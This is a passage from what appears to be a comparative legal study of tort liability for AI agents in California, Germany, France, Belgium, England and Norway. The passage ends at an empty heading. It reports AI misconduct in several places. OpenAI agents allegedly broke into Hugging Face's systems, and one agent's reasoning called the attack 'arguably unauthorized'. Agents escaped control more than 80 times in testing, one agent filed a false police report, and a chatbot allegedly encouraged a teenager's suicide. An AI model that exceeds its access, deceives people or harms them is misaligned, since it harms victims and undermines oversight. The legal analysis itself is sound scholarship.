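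Defendants have occasionally argued that an AI system is itself responsible for what it does. In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812.

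### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which AB 316 added, has barred this kind of defence, in which defendants blame the autonomy of their AI. The section covers far more than agents. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, it defines AI as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That definition would include a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications.

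The section does not create a claim or make anyone strictly liable. The bill left the general negligence clause, § 1714(a), unchanged, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists that clause as existing law. A plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove duty, breach, cause and loss. Defendants keep every other defence. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Senate floor amendments in September 2025 clarified these points, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

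If a company's AI agent sends $50,000 to a stranger, the company can no longer argue that it is not responsible because the agent made the decision. It can still argue that nobody could have expected the error because the agent had handled 20,000 payments correctly, that the customer had switched off the approval step, or that the money would have gone missing anyway because a thief had the password. Much of the evidence for the banned defence can therefore be used to support these other arguments.

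The ban probably matters most for causation. In American law, a careless defendant can escape liability by showing a superseding cause, meaning an unforeseeable, independent act by someone else that intervened and was the real cause of the harm. Section 1714.46 prevents a developer from describing its agent as that independent actor. The developer has to point to a person or a company instead, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable without using the agent's independence as an excuse in itself. Judges will have to distinguish that foreseeability argument from the banned one.

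### The suits over the July 2026 incident

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest group, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". It cites § 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking.

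The suit does not plead negligence. The computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system sue for damages, but LASST does not own Hugging Face's servers. It therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices and treats a breach of another statute as unlawful. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST also argues it is unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the harm of its unsafe decisions.

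A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, provided that the spending served an existing mission and was not just the cost of suing. LASST asks for an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. It does not ask for damages, and Constantin notes that Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the incident serious but rejects the suit.

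LASST has avoided arguments about the standard of care, but it may have a harder task, because the computer crime law applies to someone who acts knowingly and § 1714.46 does not satisfy that requirement. According to Lotz, the complaint alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first allegation depends on a court treating an agent's knowledge as the company's, as courts commonly do with an employee's knowledge. If a court does, LASST can point to an agent's written reasoning, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". The second allegation needs no new law, but LASST will have to prove that some person at OpenAI knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would require only that OpenAI should have known better.

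California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the other suit on 16 November in the same court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to end a condition that harms the whole community. It does not plead negligence either. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give investigators detailed information.

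In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Bonta also claims that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. That claim doesn't depend on who answers for the agents, because people at OpenAI wrote the promises. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

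Another mid-November complaint extends LASST's approach to the whole industry. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and ask only for an injunction. Their examples include an AI agent that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. By early December, the press had not reported a ruling in any of these cases.

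People who say that AI harmed them personally have sued for negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco in June, pleads negligent design and negligent failure to warn alongside strict product liability. The suits over the July 2026 incident may therefore establish much about what OpenAI did without settling whether a careful company would have done the same. Injunctions and penalties would not compensate Hugging Face or the other victims.

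### Google's AI summaries

A German court has gone further than California in connecting a company with its system's output. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled on 28 May on the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. When someone typed a publisher's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's summary then began with "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and dubious business practices. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other companies, did not mention the publisher.

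Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. German courts had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for what they find, so a search engine had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court held that an AI summary is Google's own statement, because the summary used its own wording and headings and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own, since it had offered the AI to the public and only it could influence the algorithms.

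The judges also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers. A newspaper is liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it. Similarly, the summary made sense on its own and carried no warning. The judges added that search engines are necessary for using the internet but AI summaries aren't. If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the false claims.

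The court granted most of the injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused two of the requested bans, one because the publisher had not shown the statement was false and the other because the summary did not contain the statement at issue. Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

The ruling is of limited help to publishers seeking damages because, as the judges pointed out, an injunction under § 1004 BGB does not require fault. A publisher that wanted compensation under § 823(1) would still have to show that Google had been careless, for example by failing to compare the summary with its sources after receiving a complaint. The judges also left open whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint, because the publisher had already complained on 2 February.

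Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, regards the decision as part of a trend. He cites a Hamburg ruling against something a chatbot made up, a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle, and a ruling in Hamm that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin decision from 1 June with the opposite outcome. A perfume brand had complained that Google's AI answers named its trademarks while pointing users to cheaper imitations. The court found that Google was not itself using the trademarks, partly because the answers kept closely to the search results and linked to them. This decision is compatible with the others because it applied trademark law, where the test is whether Google used the name to promote its own products.

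The Munich court's reasoning could apply to an agent that publishes an attack on a software maintainer, but it relied on two facts that do not always go together. Google offered the AI to the public, as a deployer does, and controlled the algorithms, as a developer does. If a newspaper put another company's chatbot on its website, the first fact would support holding the newspaper responsible, and the second would support holding the chatbot's developer responsible. The newspaper seems the better choice for an injunction, since it can take the chatbot down at once. The reasoning is harder to extend to Hugging Face, because a hacking agent makes no statement that a company could adopt as its own.

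### Is "autonomous" the wrong word?

In the complaint, the California attorney general dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". This reflects a more general argument that the word "autonomous" misleads people about responsibility, because it describes how a system picks its next step. People decide whether to run the system, what it can reach and when to stop it, so they control the risk even when they don't control what the system does. Vetrugno similarly argues that company directors don't have to understand every output but do have to govern the system.

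This is a good answer to a company that presents its agent as an unrelated third party. It also fits the July 2026 incident. The attorney general can complain that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and still insist that it was in charge, because each loss of control gave OpenAI another reason to stop the tests, and nothing an agent did prevented it from stopping them.

The fact that people remain in control of an AI agent does not by itself show that they were careless when it caused harm. A company could avoid every risk by closing, but it isn't careless merely because it stays open. Anyone who wants to hold companies liable simply because they control the risk is arguing for strict liability, and should say so. The degree of control also varies a great deal. OpenAI could change the model, the test and the environment, while a person using a booking agent can do little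 except switch it off. If a court takes "people remain in control" to mean that the user does, it may blame the person who knew least about the danger.

Autonomy still matters for any claim that requires intent or knowledge, because nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

### Dividing the bill

Several people may be liable for the same harm when the claimant proves that each person's fault contributed to it. In Germany and Belgium, each of them generally owes the victim the whole amount and can then recover part of it from the others. English courts divide the final cost among those liable according to what is just and equitable, considering how responsible each person was. Belgium's proportional liability deals with a different situation, where it is uncertain whether a person's fault contributed to the harm.

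California is less generous to plaintiffs. Defendants there are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but since 1986 each has owed only their own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a clinic's AI agent gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient's lost income and medical costs come to $300,000, and the jury values the suffering at $200,000. It finds the clinic 60% at fault for not checking the dose, the developer 30% for poor testing and the patient 10% for ignoring a clear warning on the packet.

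The patient's 10% share of the fault reduces all damages by 10%. The patient can then collect the full $270,000 in economic losses from either defendant. The clinic also owes $120,000 for suffering and the developer $60,000, so the patient receives $450,000 in total if both can pay.

It would matter a great deal if the jury could also give a share of the fault to the AI. California juries may assign fault to people who aren't defendants, and a share that nobody pays is lost to the victim as far as suffering is concerned. If the jury put 40% on the agent, 30% on the clinic, 20% on the developer and 10% on the patient, the result would be quite different:

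| How the fault is divided | Patient receives | Patient receives if the clinic is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| California, people and companies only | $450,000 | $330,000 |
| California, with 40% for the AI | $370,000 | $310,000 |
| Each defendant liable for everything | $450,000 | $450,000 |

Section 1714.46 still allows a defendant to prove the comparative fault of another "entity", and a defendant might argue that an AI agent is one. The argument should fail, because reducing damages by the AI agent's share of fault would partly restore the banned defence. The software also has no legal duty to breach.

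Developers and deployers can agree by contract who ultimately pays, and a large company may be able to impose its terms on a small one. The contract does not bind the patient, who never signed it. If the clinic had promised to cover all claims against the developer, the patient could still sue the developer, which would then have to recover the money from the clinic.

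## Which losses can be recovered

The patient who received the wrong dose could claim lost income because it followed from a bodily injury. If the clinic's agent had instead flooded a payment company with requests, and a shop owner had lost $300,000 in sales because nobody could pay by card, the clinic would have been just as careless. But an English or American court would probably dismiss the shop owner's claim because the loss is purely economic. French and Belgian courts have no rule against recovering such losses. How broad a general clause is therefore depends on which losses it covers as well as which conduct.

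### Four victims of one developer

To compare legal systems, suppose that a developer sells AI agents to four businesses and that its poor testing leads to four losses:

- A hospital's agent gives a patient the wrong dose. She is ill for two months and loses €8,000 in earnings.
- A marketing company's agent wipes the design files of an architect who uses the same cloud service. Drawing them again costs €40,000.
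- A broker's agent puts a small company's savings into a wildly unsuitable investment, which loses €50,000.
- A recruiter's agent rejects a job applicant because of her age.

None of the victims has a contract with the developer. If each can prove that the developer was at fault and caused the loss, the only remaining question is whether the law compensates that loss.

### France and Belgium

French courts compensate damage to any legitimate interest if the damage is certain, personal to the claimant and a direct result of the fault. De Rey quotes a French scholar who wrote that a French lawyer knows neither the problem of pure economic loss nor even the expression. Belgian law is just as open, and a careless person has to pay even if the victim lost only future income or business prospects. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Defining the concept of damage*, Belgian law protects interests including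 fundamental rights, freedoms and mere interests, as long as the law recognises them.

All four victims therefore have a claim in both countries. The job applicant's loss is the hardest to calculate, since she might not have got the job anyway. If a fair tool would have given her a one in four chance, and missing out on the job cost her €20,000, a Belgian judge could award her €5,000 under the rule on proportional liability, and a French judge could award the same amount for the lost chance.

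The investor's claim could bypass contractual limits on liability. The broker's contract with the company might limit liability to €10,000, and the developer's contract with the broker might limit it to €5,000. These limits would have little effect if the company could collect €50,000 from the developer in tort. A legal system can avoid this by refusing to compensate pure economic loss, or by barring tort claims for harm suffered within a contract. Belgium never excluded pure economic loss and largely lifted its bar on such tort claims in 2025, so it needed another solution.

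Article 6.3, as translated in Linklaters' *Civil Code* (2024), lets a defendant use its defences under a contract against a tort claim for breach of a contractual obligation. Its helpers, the people it uses to perform the contract, can rely on the same defences and on those in their own contracts. If the developer counted as one of the broker's helpers, the company might get only €5,000. Scholars disagree about whether a clause in a helper's own contract should bind the victim. These defences do not apply to claims for physical or psychological injury or intentional harm, so they could not reduce the patient's compensation.

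French law has moved in a similar direction. Its highest court held in 2024 that an outsider who bases a tort claim on the breach of someone else's contract has to accept the limits in that contract.

Belgian law also requires the injured interest to be personal, so a court would not normally compensate harm to the public from, say, a wave of AI-generated fake news before an election. The experts who prepared the reform proposed a provision on collective interests, but parliament did not adopt it. Future loss can be recovered only if it is certain. Nobody can recover an advantage that comes directly from their own unlawful activity, so a trader could not claim the profits that an AI agent would have made by manipulating prices.

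Belgian law is generous to people who suffer because someone else was harmed. Under Article 6.27, they can recover their losses if they have a close enough legal relationship or bond of affection with the direct victim, as the patient's partner does. "Legal relationship" could also cover a shop that has a contract with the payment company an agent knocked offline, although the developer could use the payment company's own carelessness as a defence against the shop's claim.

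### Germany

The four victims would fare very differently in Germany because § 823(1) BGB protects only the interests it lists. The patient recovers because the developer injured her body and health. The investor recovers nothing from the developer, because the list does not cover purely financial loss and nobody meant to cause harm.

The architect's claim depends on who owns the disk. German courts have treated deleting files as damage to the disk that held them, which helps if the architect kept the files on a server in the office. If they were on a rented cloud server, the disk belongs to the cloud company, and the architect would have to persuade a court that control over one's own data is "another right". Deleting other people's data is also a crime in Germany, and the architect can base a claim on that offence under § 823(2), but only if the defendant acted intentionally.

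The applicant would have to rely on the general right of personality. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court used this right to compensate a woman whom an employer had rejected because of her sex. It is uncertain whether a company that only built the tool would infringe the right.

A German claim by Hugging Face over the July 2026 incident would depend largely on whether it owned the affected machines. If the agents altered software on machines that Hugging Face owned, it could probably recover the cost of rebuilding them as property damage. If it rented the machines, that argument would be much weaker. Copying private code doesn't damage the disk that stores it, but Germany's trade secrets act allows damages for negligent as well as intentional infringement, provided that the owner took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

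### England and the United States

English negligence law reaches similar results through the duty of care. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability* that there is no general duty to protect others from purely financial loss. A claimant must show a specific reason to impose one, such as the defendant having taken on responsibility towards them. The classic example is *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966). A virus had allegedly escaped from a laboratory and infected cattle, so the authorities closed the local markets and auctioneers lost their commissions. The judge held that the institute owed a duty to the owners of the cattle but not to the auctioneers.

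American courts often reach the same result. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. Hugging Face could meet the same objection there if it sued in negligence for the cost of investigating the attack and replacing credentials. The state's computer crime law covers such costs, but it requires proof that the defendant acted knowingly.

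The usual reason for this restriction is fear of what Judge Cardozo called "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". AI agents make the fear more realistic. Suppose an agent takes a payment company offline for a day. The company spends €100,000 on repairs, and 50,000 shops each lose €200 in sales. If every shop could claim, the developer would owe €10.1 million instead of €100,000.

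Most of the shops' customers will have bought the same things elsewhere or a day later, so society lost far less than €10 million. This is a good reason not to compensate the shops in full. But some of their losses, such as spoiled food and wages for idle staff, are also losses to society, so a developer that pays only for the repairs has too little reason to prevent outages.

The contrast with France may be less sharp in practice than in the rules. De Rey cites a 2003 comparative study which found that general clauses and lists of protected interests differ much less than they first appear to. A French judge who thinks the shops' claims go too far can hold that their losses were too uncertain or too indirect. The shops would still have a better chance in France than in England, where their claims would probably fail before a court examined their losses.

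English law makes exceptions for professionals and for careless statements. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a case like Rüfner's example of the wrong bank report, the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care to an advertising agency that relied on its statements, though a disclaimer protected the bank in that case. The traveller who won against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice claimed negligent misrepresentation for a purely economic loss.

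The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects claims over false chatbot statements to focus on the company that uses the chatbot. The developer is unlikely to count as the one making the statement. The company may avoid liability if it clearly says that the answers come from AI and nobody reviews them.

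Negligence has the same elements for physical and economic loss, but a claimant with an economic loss is much more likely to fail to establish a duty of care. Bristows' *Can AI be sued* describes the taskforce's draft as treating the analysis as essentially the same for both. Because of the duty requirement, our four victims would do worse in England than in France. The investor has a claim against the broker, who owes clients a duty of care, but probably none against the developer. The applicant has no recognised negligence claim against the developer.

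The architect's position in England is unclear. In 1991 the Court of Appeal upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage because deleting and altering files had changed the magnetic particles on the disks. A civil court could use the same reasoning to treat deletion as property damage, but the architect would again face the problem that somebody else owns the disk.

| Harm | France | Belgium | Germany | England |
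|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deleted design files | Yes | Yes | Yes if the architect owned the disk, otherwise uncertain | Uncertain |
| Bad investment | Yes, subject to limits in the developer's contract | Yes, perhaps subject to limits in both contracts | No | Probably not |
| Job refused because of age | Yes, for the lost chance | Yes, in proportion to the chance | Uncertain | Probably not |

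*Whether each victim can recover from a careless developer under the general fault rules*

Soyer and Tettenborn would leave the English rule on financial loss alone, because they find it hard to see what extra threat AI poses here. One of their examples is a trader who can't land lawful goods because a government computer malfunctions. Their view was more convincing in 2023, before many agents could spend money or attack another company's systems. But they would change the rule on fault. A careful broker, for example, would have to pay if its algorithm bought something that a human broker would have been negligent to buy.

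### Belgium's new definition of damage

Belgian courts used to define damage as a sufficiently certain injury to a legitimate personal interest. Scholars thought this definition suited AI well. If a system deleted, altered, encrypted or leaked data, anyone with a factual interest in the data could claim without proving that they owned it.

Article 6.24 now defines damage as the economic and non-economic consequences of infringing a legally protected personal interest. A claimant needs both an infringed interest and a consequence. If an AI agent copies a company's customer list, it infringes the company's interest in keeping the list secret, but there may be no damage to compensate if nobody uses the copy and the company spends nothing in response. The explanatory notes list examples of interests, such as health and property, but do not define "interest" or "consequences" precisely.

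The new definition also makes it unclear what the victim of a deepfake has to prove. Belgian scholars use the example of someone who imitates another person's voice with AI. People have a right to their own voice, and most Belgian scholars regard infringing such a personality right as a fault in itself. The drafters agreed, so they saw no need to list it as a separate kind of fault. But they also gave the infringement of a personality right as an example of the infringed interest on which damage is based.

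If the imitation itself counts as the fault, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove that the imitation harmed an interest of hers and had consequences. If the imitation counts only as the infringement of her interest, she has to prove a separate fault that led to it. The scholars prefer the first reading because it fits the prevailing view.

The difference could decide a claim against an AI company. Suppose a voice-cloning service requires proof of consent, and a user gets past this reasonable check with a forged recording. If a court held that the service itself had imitated the voice, the first reading would make the service liable despite its care. Under the second, the service would probably not be liable, and the victim would have to find and sue the user. The same uncertainty affects the job applicant's claim, because a court could treat discrimination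 either as the fault or as the infringed interest.

The victim also has to show consequences. An actor can claim the fee she would have charged for the recording, but a private person may have suffered only humiliation. Article 6.26 describes non-economic damage as the consequences of an injury to physical or psychological integrity, so a court might ask whether humiliation is serious enough to count. The same article lets companies claim non-economic damage where that is compatible with their nature. A company has no body or mind, so judges almost certainly aren't meant to read the description literally.

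If someone intentionally infringes a personality right or damages a reputation to make a profit, Article 6.31 lets the judge award the victim all or part of the net profit in addition to compensation for her loss. This remedy would work well against an advertiser that knowingly used a cloned voice, but not against a developer that was merely careless.

### Victims with no other claim

The patient needs the general rules least, because she can usually sue the hospital and product liability covers bodily injury in every country in the table. In England, however, the current product liability statute generally applies to AI only when it is part of a physical product.

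The company that lost its savings can rely on its contract with the broker. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way to allocate liability among companies that supply and use AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that loses millions in sales because an AI forecast underestimated Christmas demand. What the retailer can recover will depend largely on what its supplier promised. A tort claim against the developer becomes important if the broker or supplier is bankrupt or has excluded liability.

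The job applicant can sue the employer under discrimination law, which covers age throughout the EU and in Britain. Germany's equal treatment act normally gives her only two months to claim. The act also limits compensation for non-financial harm to three months' pay if she would not have got the job anyway. In the United States, a federal court allowed a rejected applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* to pursue the software supplier as an agent of the employers who used its tools. But discrimination law covers only certain grounds, so it would not help if the tool had confused her with someone else or misread her reference.

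Soyer and Tettenborn note that English law may offer nothing to an applicant who loses a job to a software error. Data protection law sometimes fills the gap, since it allows claims for distress as well as lost money. However, the defendant must have broken that law's rules on handling personal data, and a developer that never handled the applicant's data probably has not. Soyer and Tettenborn propose a new fault-based claim for harm to dignity or reputation, which would suit people like the applicant, who cannot insure themselves against such a loss.

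Victims of false statements can sue for defamation, which in England does not require them to prove carelessness. In Germany, an injunction like the one against Google's search summaries can stop the statement but does not compensate the victim.

The architect depends most on the general rules because she has no contract with the marketing company or the developer, and the new Product Liability Directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. If she has neither a backup nor insurance, her compensation may depend on whether she lives in Belgium or Germany, and in Germany on whether her files were on her own disk.

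## How courts adapt old rules to new machines

The architect could still win in Germany without new legislation if a court recognised her control over her data as "another right". People who think general tort law can handle AI expect judges to take many such steps, because judges in France, Norway and the common-law countries have adapted broad rules to new machines before. Those changes usually took decades.

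### A French sentence about things

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code opens with a sentence that makes people liable for harm caused by things in their custody. For most of the nineteenth century, lawyers read it as only an introduction to the articles that followed, on animals and collapsing buildings. A worker hurt by a machine therefore had to prove the employer was at fault, which was often impossible after an explosion.

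The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, changed this on 16 June 1896 in the *Teffaine* case. A mechanic had died when the engine of a steam tug exploded because of a construction defect. The court held the tug's owner liable under the opening sentence alone. The owner could not escape liability by proving that the engine's builder was to blame or that the defect was hidden.

Parliament gave injured workers a separate right to compensation in 1898, so they soon needed the ruling less. The new reading became important again once cars were common. In April 1925 a lorry hit a child, Lise Jand'heur, and an appeal court refused to apply the sentence to a vehicle that had a driver. The Court of Cassation disagreed in 1927 and sent the case to a different appeal court, in Lyon, which refused to follow that decision. On 13 February 1930 the Court of Cassation's united chambers settled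 the question by holding that the custodian is liable whether or not a person was moving the thing, and whether or not it had a defect. The custodian could escape liability only by proving force majeure or another outside cause, so proof of careful driving was no longer enough.

Judges took 126 years to turn the sentence into a general rule of strict liability, the last 34 of them after *Teffaine*. A victim now has to prove only that a thing caused the harm and that the defendant had custody of it. If the thing was not moving, as with a staircase, the victim must also show that it was abnormal in some way.

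Belgian judges read the same sentence differently. In 1904 their highest court accepted strict liability only for things with a defect, and Article 6.16 of the new Belgian code keeps that condition. Since two courts drew different rules from identical words, nobody can be sure how judges will interpret a broad clause in AI cases.

### Is an AI agent a thing?

If a French court treated an AI agent as a thing, Article 1242 would help victims far more than any fault rule. The claimant would not have to prove carelessness, and the defendant could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody expected the agent's choice. Such a choice would not count as an outside cause either, because it comes from the thing itself.

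A delivery robot is obviously a thing, but an agent running on a server is a harder case. French courts have applied the rule to gas and electricity, so a thing does not have to be solid. They have not settled whether software counts, and scholars disagree. In 2017 the Ministry of Justice published a draft reform that would have limited the rule to tangible things, but parliament never adopted it.

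The claimant would also have to show who had custody. In the *Franck* case of 1941, a thief stole a doctor's car and killed a postman with it. The Court of Cassation held that the doctor was no longer the custodian, because he had lost the use, direction and control of it. A business that chooses an agent's tasks, gives it access to accounts and can switch it off seems to have all three. The business might object that nobody directs a system that picks its own steps. But French courts have been strict about people who lose control of a thing. In 1964 the Court of Cassation held a driver liable as custodian even though he had an epileptic seizure at the wheel.

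Choosing between the developer and the deployer would be more difficult. The Court of Cassation accepted in 1956, in a case about exploding oxygen cylinders, that one company may have custody of a thing's internal structure while another has custody of its use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers could be the custodian of the structure, and the deployer the custodian of the use. However, an agent may delete a database because of both its training and its instructions, and experts would have to work out which mattered. The July 2026 incident would be simpler, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. The main legal question for a French court would be whether software counts as a thing.

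Belgian law similarly defines the custodian as the person with independent power to direct and control the thing, and presumes that this is the owner. Belgian lawyers have traditionally applied the rule to tangible things, so it is much more likely to cover a robot than a software agent on a server. The victim must also prove that the thing was defective, which now means that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect in the circumstances. A robot that runs into a pedestrian in broad daylight would probably count as defective. A diagnostic tool that is wrong once in 100 cases might not if doctors are wrong three times in 100, even though a patient it misdiagnoses suffers just as much.

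### Suing a manufacturer without a contract

Common-law judges had to remove a restriction on injury claims that they had created themselves. In *Winterbottom v Wright* (1842), a mail coach broke down and injured its driver, who sued the contractor responsible for maintaining it. The English court rejected the claim because the driver had no contract with the contractor, and one judge feared that such suits would otherwise have no limit. In 1852, New York judges made an exception for a mislabeled jar of poison because the mistake put lives in immediate danger.

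In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co* (1916), Donald MacPherson was thrown from his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it properly. Judge Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it knows will use a product if careless manufacture would make the product dangerous. Buick knew that the dealer would almost certainly not be riding in the car, so a duty owed only to the dealer would not have protected the people at risk.

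The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928, May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a Scottish café and said she found a decomposed snail in the bottle. A friend had paid for the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. By three votes to two, the Lords held that a manufacturer could owe her a duty, and Lord Atkin said that people must take reasonable care to avoid acts they can foresee would injure their "neighbour". The Lords assumed her story was true, and the parties settled before any court decided whether it was.

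Because of these decisions, a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system can sue the developer, even if she never dealt with that developer. But she still has to prove that the developer was careless. German judges eased that burden for victims of defective products in their 1968 fowl pest ruling.

The line of cases that began with *MacPherson* and *Donoghue* mainly protects people against injury and property damage. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts extend it in two ways. They would allow claims for economic or emotional harm if a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing, such as tricking someone out of their savings. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a claimant use the malfunction itself as evidence that the product was defective. The second change would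 help someone who can show what an agent did but cannot find out how its developer trained it.

The British Columbia Law Institute report rejects the comparison with human wrongdoing, concluding that judges can't measure non-human behaviour against human reasonableness. That seems right for errors that no person would make, such as a driving system mistaking a pattern of shadows for a wall. It is less convincing for lies, threats and theft, which are recognisable whether a person or a machine commits them.

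### Norwegian judges and dangerous activities

Norwegian judges went further, as they had no code provision to reinterpret. From the late nineteenth century, they held businesses and public bodies liable without fault for certain risks, an approach lawyers call non-statutory strict liability. In 1905 the Supreme Court applied it to a burst water main. The courts ask whether an activity creates a risk that is continuous, typical of that activity and greater than the ordinary risks of daily life. They also consider who can best bear the loss, for instance through insurance.

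Whether this covers AI is disputed. Askeland (2024), in *Basis of Liability for Damage to Property Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a drone whose software chooses its own route. The drone drops a heavy load on a greenhouse, causing 200,000 kroner of damage and lost business. EU product liability rules will cover personal injuries but not business property, so a Norwegian court would have to decide whether the software's manufacturer is strictly liable or liable only if it was at fault.

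Several Norwegian authors want to give up judge-made strict liability for this kind of loss, partly to bring Norway into line with other European countries. They also think technical failure no longer justifies strict liability. Askeland replies that they did not consider AI systems, which can cause harm without any human decision behind it.

His argument works well for the drone, because heavy objects falling from the sky are a continuous and typical risk of drone delivery. It might not help a company whose files an office agent has deleted, because the developer could say that employees often delete files by mistake, so the risk is ordinary.

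| Where | What judges changed | Time | What victims no longer had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Made custodians of things strictly liable (1804 text, 1896 and 1930 rulings) | 126 years | Fault |
| New York | Extended negligence to manufacturers (1852 to 1916) | 64 years | A contract with the manufacturer |
| United Kingdom | Extended negligence to manufacturers (1842 to 1932) | 90 years | A contract with the manufacturer |
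| Norway | Created strict liability for exceptional risks (established by the early 1900s) | A few decades | Fault |

These figures exaggerate how slow the judges were, since many of the machines were newer than the rules. Americans had been buying cars for about 20 years when *MacPherson* was decided, and the French for about 40 years when *Jand'heur* was. But people injured in the meantime had to sue under the old rules.

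### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American courts have begun to apply product liability and negligence to AI systems. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been talking on the company's app, Character.AI, to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, which allegedly encouraged him, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

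The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), they also argued that product liability does not apply to a service or to "intangible content and ideas". If they had won on the second point, Garcia would have lost the claims that depend on a defect in the app and had to rely on others, such as negligence.

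On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She treated Character.AI as a product because the complaint blamed defects in its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Google stayed in the case because the complaint sufficiently alleged that Google had given Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia.

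A filing of 7 January 2026 then showed that the parties had settled. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reports that the terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases. Lawyers now cite the May 2025 ruling widely, but it is one trial judge's preliminary decision. Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and no appeal court reviewed her decision.

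### Raine v. OpenAI

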